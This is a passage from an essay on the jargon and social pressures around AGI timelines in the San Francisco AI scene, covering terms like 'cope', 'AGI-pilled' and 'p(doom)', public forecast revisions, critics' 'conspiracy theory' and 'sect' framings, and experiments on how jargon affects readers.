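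Punishing the critic also seemed to make praise look more sincere. A third group of 45 students read about someone who had praised the passage in a discussion, and guessed the rating he had given it earlier on a confidential form. Their guesses averaged 7.7 out of 10 if they learned that he had also given a critic of the passage a low mark for competence, and 6.3 if he had given the critic and a fellow admirer the same mark.

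A lab employee who privately expects AGI in 2040 might therefore answer a skeptic's post with "cope" so that his colleagues won't question his views. The conditions for this are partly in place. In a pilot study, students ignored the invented tasters who preferred the vinegar wine, which suggests that this kind of pressure works best when people aren't sure of the answer. Nobody can yet check when AGI will arrive. But the wine and text experiments used small groups of strangers and don't show how often anyone in San Francisco does this, and most people who call a forecast "cope" may well mean it.

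Calling other people's views "cope" may also fail to convince anyone that the speaker is sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to cases in which audiences readily suspect that someone is punishing others to hide his own deviance. The word also takes only a second to type, so using it doesn't prove much about anyone's convictions.

The spread of an unpopular norm also depends on how many other people each person can see. In a computer simulation in Centola, Willer and Macy's *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), a few fanatics could spread a norm that nearly everyone disliked when each person saw only their immediate neighbours, but not when everyone could see everyone. A hacker house with eight residents is a bit like the first case, while the scene as a whole is closer to the second, since its members argue on X and invite doubters to their conferences.

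### Karpathy at the house party

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, gave the best-known testimony. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had watched predictions about AI turn out well or badly for about 15 years, and that AGI "just feels like a decade to me". The next day he wrote on X that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at a San Francisco AI house party, but still optimistic next to "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) reprints the post.

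A tenth to a fifth of ten years is one to two years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a response on LessWrong, did the same sum and remarked that "those house parties must be crazy". Timelines that short would have been more extreme than those of some of the forecasters best known for expecting AGI soon. FutureSearch, which had worked on the forecasts for the scenario AI 2027, collected the latest estimates from other contributors. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029, about four years away, and Eli Lifland's was roughly 2032, about seven years away.

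Karpathy may have been exaggerating for effect, or the guests with the shortest timelines may have talked the most. He may also have misjudged what most guests believed, as the students did with drinking. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of AI 2027 had made a similar mistake, having mostly heard people worry about the next few years. Another replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought something like 2032 to 2037 most likely. The party forecast did have at least one real supporter, though, since Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch wrote that his own view was closer to the house party's than to Karpathy's.

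The interview doesn't seem to have harmed Karpathy. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reported that the interview sent "shockwaves through the tech world". One chief executive wrote that if it didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy protested that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

He is a poor test of the claim, though, because everyone already knew he was well informed. If listeners are 99% sure of that beforehand, then with the same invented rates of 30% and 80%, hearing him give a long timeline lowers their estimate only to 97%. If they think a new hire is 50% likely to be well informed, hearing the same thing from the new hire lowers their estimate to 27%.

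A good reputation doesn't always protect a speaker. Loury describes how Philipp Jenninger, the president of West Germany's parliament, had to resign after a speech in 1988 on the fiftieth anniversary of Kristallnacht, the Nazi attack on German Jews. Jenninger was a lifelong opponent of Nazism, but he broke a taboo by recounting what ordinary Germans had admired in Hitler without clearly separating their opinions from his own. Saying that AGI is ten years off isn't remotely like that, and people who disagreed with Karpathy mostly just said so.

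In June 2026, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, complained more broadly that "taking AGI seriously" was a condition of being thought serious and good. This is close to what Loury means by classification, since a person who fails the condition looks worse in character as well as in judgement. It also fits the post from the same month in which roon treated being AGI-pilled as a proxy for human capital. But someone can take AGI seriously and expect it in 2045. If Ngo is right, the people most at risk of losing standing are those who are indifferent to AGI, and a forecaster who has a long timeline but appears worried might keep theirs.

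*Updating my AI timelines* is a first-person account of getting a label. Its author became known for publicly offering to bet against people with short timelines, and he came to feel that others saw him as "a long AI timelines guy", which he hadn't intended. He then changed his mind about timelines, for reasons he lists, and wrote the post partly to make his new position clear. He doesn't mention losing a friend or a job.

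People who successfully hide a long timeline won't show up in evidence like this. They can't easily complain about having to hide it either, because anyone who writes "I keep my timelines to myself" has more or less revealed that their timelines are unpopular. An anonymous survey would be more informative. If people at the labs gave clearly later dates anonymously than under their own names, some of them would have to be giving earlier dates in public than they believe.

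### How "long" came to mean ten years

Helen Toner observed in an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, that the boundary between "short" and "long" has moved. She recalls that people used to need strong evidence to argue that human-level AI might arrive before 2050. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The usual disagreement was over whether it might arrive within a couple of decades, so that everyone had better prepare, or wouldn't, so that preparing was a waste of time.

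By about 2021, some LessWrong users were calling twenty years "long". One user objected that this made a radical view sound like the consensus. Another user, who had short timelines himself, replied that the people he considered reasonable had median estimates between about two and forty years away. He thought calling ten years "short" was no more neutral than calling twenty years "long", and suggested that everyone just give numbers. The first user agreed, but the practice didn't catch on.

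A forecaster whose median forecast for AGI has been 2040 since 2016 would have sounded rash to most AI researchers that year, when 2040 was 24 years away. In 2021 it was 19 years away, close to the line that the LessWrong users were arguing about. In 2026 it is 14 years away, and people at a San Francisco party would say she has long timelines. She may once have had to defend herself to people who thought she believed science fiction, and would now have to defend the same forecast to people who think she is behind the times.

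The vocabulary itself could hurt the standing of someone who expects AGI in 2040. "2040" means the same thing every year, but "long timelines" now covers both her and people who think AGI is centuries away. If listeners have a low opinion of those people, they will think less of her too unless she gives the date.

### Pressure in the other direction

People in the scene have also complained about pressure to give long timelines. In the 2021 exchange, the user who expected AGI soon said that short timelines carried more stigma, because most of the public thought they were crazier. He also said that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet about it, or were evasive about their reasons, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas.

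Two years earlier, a LessWrong essay had called short timelines a kind of scam. It argued that people had incentives to believe AGI was near, and cited as evidence the irritated replies that Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, had received from AI researchers on Twitter. Several readers answered that the pressure favoured long timelines, because most AI researchers still thought AGI was far off and associated short timelines with hype. The field had been through "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew their money, and many researchers feared another. One reader said somebody could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines.

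A researcher quoted in the essay also wrote in. He said he was considerably more skeptical about AGI than Marcus was, so he can't have been irritated with Marcus for doubting that AGI was near. The essay's author apologised and added a note. As this case shows, a hostile reply to a skeptic isn't always a reaction to the skepticism.

Ajeya Cotra wrote an influential forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2020. Her median date for "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she reported that her timelines had become considerably shorter, and that very short ones had meanwhile become much more common on LessWrong.

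Years later, after AI had improved much faster than the original forecast implied, critics suggested that social pressure had influenced the date. On this theory, 2050 sounded respectable, and if one of her assumptions had pointed to an earlier year, she would have adjusted another without noticing. A defender replied that her main error was an estimate of how fast algorithms were improving, which came from the only study available, so she had little room to adjust anything. A critic answered that she did have room, since her 2022 update had changed about five parts of the model. She had also said that her views had changed mostly through thinking and talking with people, and they had changed in the same direction as everyone else's.

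None of this shows that social pressure changed Cotra's forecast. People who talk to each other and read the same papers often change their minds together, even when nobody is afraid of sounding odd. But if social pressure did affect her, it pushed her towards a long timeline. Some critics have since called people who believed in 2050 fools, so stating a long timeline did carry a social penalty, but only after the forecast had started to look wrong.

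If all these accounts are right, the pressure in the scene changed direction within a few years, which would make sense. Before ChatGPT, people in AI safety had to convince sceptical professors and funders that they weren't cranks. By 2025 a newcomer was more likely to need the approval of people at the labs.

### Forecasts that moved in public

Forecasters lengthened their timelines openly in 2025. Kokotajlo wrote on X that August that his median had moved from 2028 to 2029, partly because progress had been slightly slower than he expected. Nikola Jurkovic lengthened his timeline from about three years to about four. FutureSearch had predicted from the start that one of the early steps in AI 2027 would take about three times as long as the other contributors thought, and it presented these changes as slight evidence for its own forecast.

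Timelines changed direction again within months. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, recorded a video explaining why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but the mood shifted before he could publish it. Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October and "alien tools" two months later. By July, Wiblin was reviewing the new evidence for short timelines and telling his audience that it was less decisive than it looked.

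The people who announced these changes so freely probably did not fear for their reputations. But Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to 2029 left him well within the short-timelines camp, so nobody would take him for a skeptic. His example shows that a forecaster can safely add a year, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a junior safety researcher who moved from 2029 to 2050.

Some people with long timelines or strong doubts have done well. Other forecasters still cite Ege Erdil, whose median is 2045. Timothy B. Lee has a newsletter and gets invited to The Curve. Emily Bender co-wrote a book against AI hype, and David Sacks was advising the president when he called AGI overhyped. But Bender and Sacks don't need the San Francisco scene's good opinion, and Loury's model predicts that people in their position will be the ones who speak up. Erdil and Lee are better evidence against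 a heavy penalty because they work among people who disagree with them, though both give detailed reasons, which should protect them.

### The words and the belief behind them

The example with 200 speakers doesn't depend on slang. A listener who thinks well-informed people expect AGI soon will draw the same conclusion from "my timelines are long" as from "I don't think this will happen before 2045". Karpathy and Ngo weren't complaining about vocabulary either. Karpathy was comparing dates, and Ngo's phrase, "taking AGI seriously", is ordinary English.

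Some disadvantages of having a long timeline don't depend on what people think of the person who has it. A funder that expects AGI within ten years will prefer projects that produce results within ten years. A researcher whose project needs thirty won't get the grant, even if everyone at the foundation admires her. She can't fix this by choosing her words more carefully, because her timeline is clear from the project's length.

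The vocabulary could still make long timelines harder to state. Newcomers who hear "AGI-pilled" used as a compliment for good reasoning can come to associate long timelines with ignorance before they have met a well-informed doubter. "Cope" makes it easier to punish someone for a forecast. "Timelines", however, probably helps a skeptic, because using the word suggests that she has followed the debate.

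A variant of the written matched-guise test could separate these effects. Four groups of readers would each see one short post on X, with or without a reply, and rate the forecaster's judgement out of ten. Suppose the average ratings were as follows:

| Forecast | Reply | Rating of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | None | 6.0 |
| 2045 | None | 5.0 |
| 2045 | "I disagree, I'd say 2029." | 4.8 |
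| 2045 | "Cope. 2029." | 4.5 |

In these invented results, the forecaster loses 1.0 point for giving the later date, another 0.2 when someone disagrees with her, and a further 0.3 for the insult. The date would account for two-thirds of the total loss and the insult for a fifth. The real figures might be very different. The insult might even help the forecaster, if readers sided with her against someone who answered so rudely.

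The belief in long timelines probably matters much more than the vocabulary, at least when money or a job is at stake. A manager hiring for a project that assumes AGI by 2029 has good reason to care if a candidate expects it in 2045, and he would care just as much if nobody called forecasts "cope". The words may matter more online, where strangers see one post and a reply and know nothing else about either person.

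## Whether this is more than ordinary professional jargon

Several critics compare the AI scene to a sect, or its belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. Hardly anyone compares sailors, surgeons or lawyers to a sect, though they also use words that outsiders don't understand. If the critics are right, the vocabulary helps protect a belief from evidence. A more ordinary explanation is that people who discuss the same subject every day have coined short, sometimes rude, names for things.

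### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, makes the case at length. The article ran in MIT Technology Review, and someone reposted the full text on leaf.dance. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A conspiracy theory needs a story flexible enough to survive disappointment, a hidden truth that believers uncover, and a hope of being saved from the horrors of this world.
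2. The story of AGI is flexible. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, and when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed its fans in 2025, believers moved their dates back instead of doubting that AGI would come.
3. Believers talk as if they had seen a hidden truth. Heaven feels that researchers who mention AGI as a given know something he doesn't, but none of them has been able to tell him what it is.
4. AGI promises salvation, including cures for disease, abundance, and solutions to problems that politics has failed to solve.
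5. The companies building AI gain the most from the belief. If anyone is pulling strings behind the scenes, it is the people who promote AGI hardest.

Heaven grants that AGI isn't exactly a conspiracy theory, and says he isn't dismissing what its believers have achieved. He traces how the idea moved from the fringe to the centre of the industry. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI", told him that conference audiences were still rolling their eyes at DeepMind's founders in 2010. This history is weak evidence either way, since geologists also scoffed at continental drift before they accepted it.

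For the second step, Heaven draws on Jeremy Cohen, who studied an Arizona group called People Unlimited whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong, so no death could count against the belief.

Moving a date back isn't suspicious in itself, though. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 30% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2030, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. If 2027 ends without AGI, she has to drop the first possibility and scale up the other two, to 37.5% (30/80) for 2028 to 2030 and 62.5% (50/80) for later or never. Her median moves from the end of 2030 to a later date just because she followed the rules of probability. She would resemble People Unlimited if her confidence that AGI was about to arrive never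 fell, however many predicted dates passed.

Some people may have a reason to talk that way. A senior executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street if it were further off, and there would be no point if it were almost here. The scene's best-known forecasters behave differently, publishing their dates and revising them. As the evidence changed, several pushed their dates back in 2025 and moved them closer in 2026. If 2027 ends without the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect, anyone will be able to see how they respond.

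Heaven's third step is the most relevant to vocabulary. "AGI-pilled" and "feel the AGI" both describe the belief as something a person sees or feels rather than a conclusion they reached. But David Krueger, an AI researcher who thinks AGI may be about five years away, told Heaven that the charge of faith was "completely backwards", because in his view the skeptics are denying the obvious. Each man thinks the other has failed to see something, which doesn't establish who is right.

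### Whom a vague word serves

Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue in a June 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press that "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people who use them. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no pithy definition. Hanna and Bender think the term is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it.

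They describe two effects of taking the idea seriously. It makes a program that is good at one thing, such as predicting words, seem able to do science or repair public services. It also gives powerful people an excuse to neglect present problems. Their best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said nobody should worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They advise readers who hear someone promise or threaten AGI to ask what problem that person would rather not discuss.

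The example about science is less convincing now that AI agents have solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The example about climate change is more convincing, because a government that knew exactly which power stations to build would still have to persuade voters to pay for them. The AI Now Institute develops this point, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". People who promoted earlier technologies as solutions to social problems had to explain how those solutions would work, whereas people who promote AGI can say that the AGI will figure that out.

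It is harder to show that the term is vague because the vagueness serves somebody. Legg told Heaven that he had no very clear definition in mind when he suggested the name "AGI", and was thinking more of a field of study than of a thing. Biologists still disagree about how to define life, and nobody suspects them of hiding anything. A vague term becomes a problem when someone draws a precise conclusion from it, as Schmidt did.

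### Religion, fear and conformity

In *The Majority AI View*, the tech entrepreneur Anil Dash (2025) accuses AI's promoters of turning a useful technology into "some weird religion that you beat people over the head with". Virtually all the tech experts he talks to, he says, think language models are useful but absurdly overhyped, and want people to treat AI as a normal technology. He says they keep quiet because they fear for their careers, especially after years of layoffs.

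Dash doesn't say how many people he talked to, and a well-known critic of the industry will tend to hear from people who agree with him. His account also fits poorly with the idea of a sect, because if almost everyone privately holds the moderate view, the typical tech worker is an employee afraid of the boss rather than a convert. Dash and Heaven may be describing different people, since most engineers at most technology companies don't work on AGI.

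In Gazetteer SF's interview *‘They’ve pickled each others’ brains’* (January 2026), Dash talked mainly about the money and politics of the industry's leaders. He said, for example, that venture capitalists openly compare notes on the companies that come to them for funding. That is one way a small group can end up with the same opinions, but the interview isn't evidence about AGI slang.

Monroe (2026) goes further in *The AGI Inquisition*, writing that believers in AGI treat a simple request for evidence as a lack of faith, and that critics such as Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru face growing abuse online. He says companies are "surely" behind part of the abuse, but offers no evidence. He explains it by saying that believers dimly sense that the industry is running into hard limits and can't accept it. Believers allege the same kind of denial when they call a skeptic's view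 "cope".

The religious comparison has the most support for the rationalist community. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes its Secular Solstice in December 2025, when nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall with a choir and readings, and the chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest point, Raymond Arnold, who founded the event, told the audience he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold has described his role in the community as "village priest". The stories people tell about AI also have religious precedents. The Social Science Research Council points out that in some of them, as in many Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, paradise follows upheaval.

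A community can have rituals and still argue freely. Many churches have members who disagree about nearly everything, and it is hard to contradict the director in some laboratories that have no rituals. Finding out whether the scene's words discourage thought requires looking at how people use them.

### The ordinary case for jargon

Jargon saves time. The four-word question "What are your timelines?" stands in for something like "In what year do you think it becomes more likely than not that an AI can do most of the intellectual work people do?" Shulman and Bullock (2020) argue in *Don't dumb it down* that technical terms carry information precisely and efficiently, and that this matters most when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. They were writing about public health, but safety researchers who think AI could kill people have the same reason to be exact.

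People outside AI also use jargon to show that they belong. The science writer Chris Woolston reports that Hillary Shulman, who studies communication at Ohio State University, often sees graduate students use technical language this way. Another researcher's student had heard from women in science who felt that plain language would harm their careers, because people already took them less seriously.

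This defence is strong for "timelines" and fairly strong for "p(doom)", but weak for "cope", which is no more exact than "wishful thinking" and only one word shorter.

Critics of the AI scene have a vocabulary too, and its best-known terms are "stochastic parrot" and "hype". "TESCREAL", which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres popularised, is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Globaia's guide to them lists Ben Goertzel, who wants to build AGI, under cosmism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop anyone from building it, is a rationalist, so the same label covers both men. Gebru and Torres want to show that these movements share a history, and a single word helps them do that, but it also lets a reader dismiss Yudkowsky for something Goertzel said.

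Some people on the critics' side have noticed problems with their own vocabulary. The essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* asks whether "hype" is the right complaint about a government that uses AI to intimidate its workers, since that harm comes from what AI can actually do. A reader who had called the chants at OpenAI cultish made a similar criticism of AI's "self-professed haters" in a comment below the leaf.dance repost of Heaven's article. He thought much of their talk was a performance of loyalty to the group, and he objected to calling everything AI produces "slop".

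### Four tests

Four questions could help tell ordinary jargon from words that protect a belief.

| Test | AGI-pilled | p(doom) | Cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone define it for an outsider without loss? | Nearly; the hint of conversion is hard to keep | Yes, and a good definition is clearer than the term | Yes |
| Can a member use it while disagreeing? | Yes | Yes | Yes, against believers as well as skeptics |
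| Does it shorten an argument or end it? | Shortens it as a description; can end it as praise | Usually starts one | Usually ends it |
| Can the group mock it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The test of definition is the easiest to pass. Defining "AGI-pilled" as "convinced that AGI is coming soon and matters enormously" leaves out only the joke about the pill. An outsider given a careful definition of "p(doom)" may even understand it better than insiders do, because the definition has to specify which catastrophe the number covers and by when. But passing this test is weak evidence that a word is harmless, since most insults are also easy to define.

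Skeptics can also use all three terms. Timothy B. Lee calls other people AGI-pilled but isn't AGI-pilled himself, and Yann LeCun has given a p(doom) below 0.01%. A skeptic can call a founder's hopes of utopia cope. If the terms belonged to a creed, skeptics would find it awkward to use them without seeming to accept it. That does happen with "AGI" itself, which Bender and Hanna put in quotation marks.

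The words differ most in how they affect an argument. Two people who learn that their p(doom)s are 2% and 60% usually want to know why they disagree. "AGI-pilled" is harmless as a description, as in "she's AGI-pilled, so she'll want to talk about 2028", but it can end an argument when people use it as roon described, as a compliment for good reasoning. "Cope" is meant to end arguments. If a speaker calls a view cope and then explains what is wrong with it, the argument can continue because of the explanation.

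People in the scene constantly joke about their own vocabulary. "P(doom)" was partly a joke from the start, "-pilled" is mostly one, and people who say "cope" also talk of "copium". Goertzel told Heaven that working on AGI once took vision and stubbornness, but is now almost what "your grandma tells you to do to get a job". True believers in a sect rarely talk about their faith like that. But joking about a belief doesn't prove that people can doubt it. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, observed that technology executives say superintelligence will kill us, "but they're laughing while they say it", which makes it easy to feel that everything is fine. Her point is that a joke can help people live with a frightening belief without examining it. A better test would be whether someone at a lab party can make fun of the idea that AGI is near and get the believers to laugh.

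The critics' words do unevenly on the same tests. "Stochastic parrot" is easy to define and makes a disputable claim about how language models work. "TESCREAL" does worse on the disagreement test, because the people it describes rarely use it except to object to it. "Hype" is like "cope" in that someone can say it about any new result without reading about it.

### Thought-terminating clichés

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton introduced the term "thought-terminating cliché" in a 1961 book on "thought reform" in Communist China. Such a cliché reduces a large, difficult question to a short, memorable phrase that sounds final. One of his examples was "bourgeois mentality", which people could say of anyone who wanted to express himself or consider another point of view, without having to discuss whether he was right to want that.

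"Cope" fits this description well when it is the whole reply, because it sounds final and can be said in response to anything a doubter says. "P(doom)" hardly fits, because although it compresses a large question into a short phrase, people say it to get an answer.

Lifton listed language built on thought-terminating clichés as one of eight features of what he called totalism, along with control over what people could hear and pressure to confess. He also thought that every group uses some of this language. People in San Francisco can read AI's critics whenever they like, and many regularly do. The layoffs that Dash describes put real pressure on people, but employees in any declining industry face the same pressure. So "cope" can be a thought-terminating cliché without the scene being a totalist group.

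"AGI" may be a more serious case than any of the slang when people use it as an explanation, because research suggests that scientific jargon can make a poor explanation more satisfying. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In one, people read circular explanations, such as that crushing candy can produce light because the candy is crushed. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" raised the average satisfaction rating from about 2.8 to 3.5, although it explained nothing to someone who didn't know what a lepton was. Made-up words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect. Adding jargon to an already complete explanation made no detectable difference to satisfaction.

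Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. "AGI will solve climate change" has this kind of gap because it leaves out how AGI would do so. Someone who has heard that AGI is nearly all-powerful may assume that the word accounts for the missing steps.

The experiments also suggest a remedy. When people had to write their own explanation of the phenomenon, their satisfaction with the jargon version fell by about 0.4 points. A follow-up question that the circular explanation couldn't answer also made the jargon less impressive. So if someone at dinner says that AGI will end poverty, asking what it would do in its first month can help show whether they have an argument beyond the word itself.

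### What jargon does to outsiders

Jargon impressed outsiders in the lepton experiments, but it can also drive them away. Shulman and three colleagues tested this with 650 American adults for *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*. Everyone read three short paragraphs online, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half the participants read versions full of technical terms, according to Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020). They read that a surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the others read that programming made its movements more precise and less shaky.

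Those who read the jargon felt less interested in science afterwards, less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Half of them could see definitions by hovering over underlined terms, but this made no difference. Shulman's explanation is that hard words make people feel they don't belong, and that a definition comes too late to change that.

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among the same 650 people, the jargon versions averaged 4.57 on a seven-point scale for ease of reading and the plain ones 5.27. People who found the text harder were more inclined to argue with it, saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. These further effects of jargon were small, at about a fifth of a point for inclination to argue and a tenth for risk and support.

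The finding about definitions calls for caution because readers had to look for the definitions, and the researchers did not test how well anyone understood the text. Each three-sentence paragraph also contained ten technical terms. A newspaper article that uses "p(doom)" once and explains it in the next clause is much easier to read and might not put anyone off.

Urgency may matter too. In their later experiment, Shulman and Bullock showed 393 people information about COVID-19, flooding or federal emergency policy, in plain or technical language. They ran it in late March and early April 2020, when much of the United States was going into lockdown. The technical terms made the passages on floods and policy harder to read, but had no detectable effect on the COVID-19 passage. The researchers think people who are worried enough will put up with difficult words. The difference between COVID-19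 and policy was clear, but the difference between COVID-19 and floods was slightly too weak to rule out chance.

In the same data, difficult reading made the flood warning 0.16 points less credible on a seven-point scale. But among people who found the texts equally easy, those who read the technical versions rated them 0.35 points more credible. Together, the two effects give jargon a small net gain of 0.19 points, even for floods. Technical words can evidently make a warning sound expert to readers who don't struggle with them.

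### Warning the public about AI

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously are often writing for readers who aren't yet alarmed, so the results for floods and policy are probably a better guide than those for COVID-19. The flood and policy results give some support to Isaac King's advice to drop "p(doom)" in public, though his worry that the term has become a shibboleth is a separate reason. In the experiment with 650 people, the definitions used the same words as the plain version, so a writer who has a good definition can use it instead of the term.

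Jacob Coxon's resignation note from Anthropic shows that a warning can reach a wide audience without jargon. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Duncan reports that the post had more than a hundred million views within a day, and that over two dozen members of Congress called for action. The wording alone doesn't explain the response. Coxon had also worked at two leading labs, and he gave up shares he would have received two months later.

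Plain language didn't protect him from suspicion either. Elon Musk called the affair a psy-op, and Duncan responded by investigating the community behind such warnings, starting with the Solstice. Readers who suspect a sect will want to know who is speaking and why, even when the language is clear. The best reply is probably an argument they can check without trusting the speaker.

Safety researchers lose no meaning when they tell each other, "My p(doom) is 20%, mostly because my timelines are short." At a town meeting, one of them could say, "I think there is a one-in-five chance that AI kills everyone. Companies may build machines that outthink us within a few years, and nobody yet knows how to make sure we could stop them."
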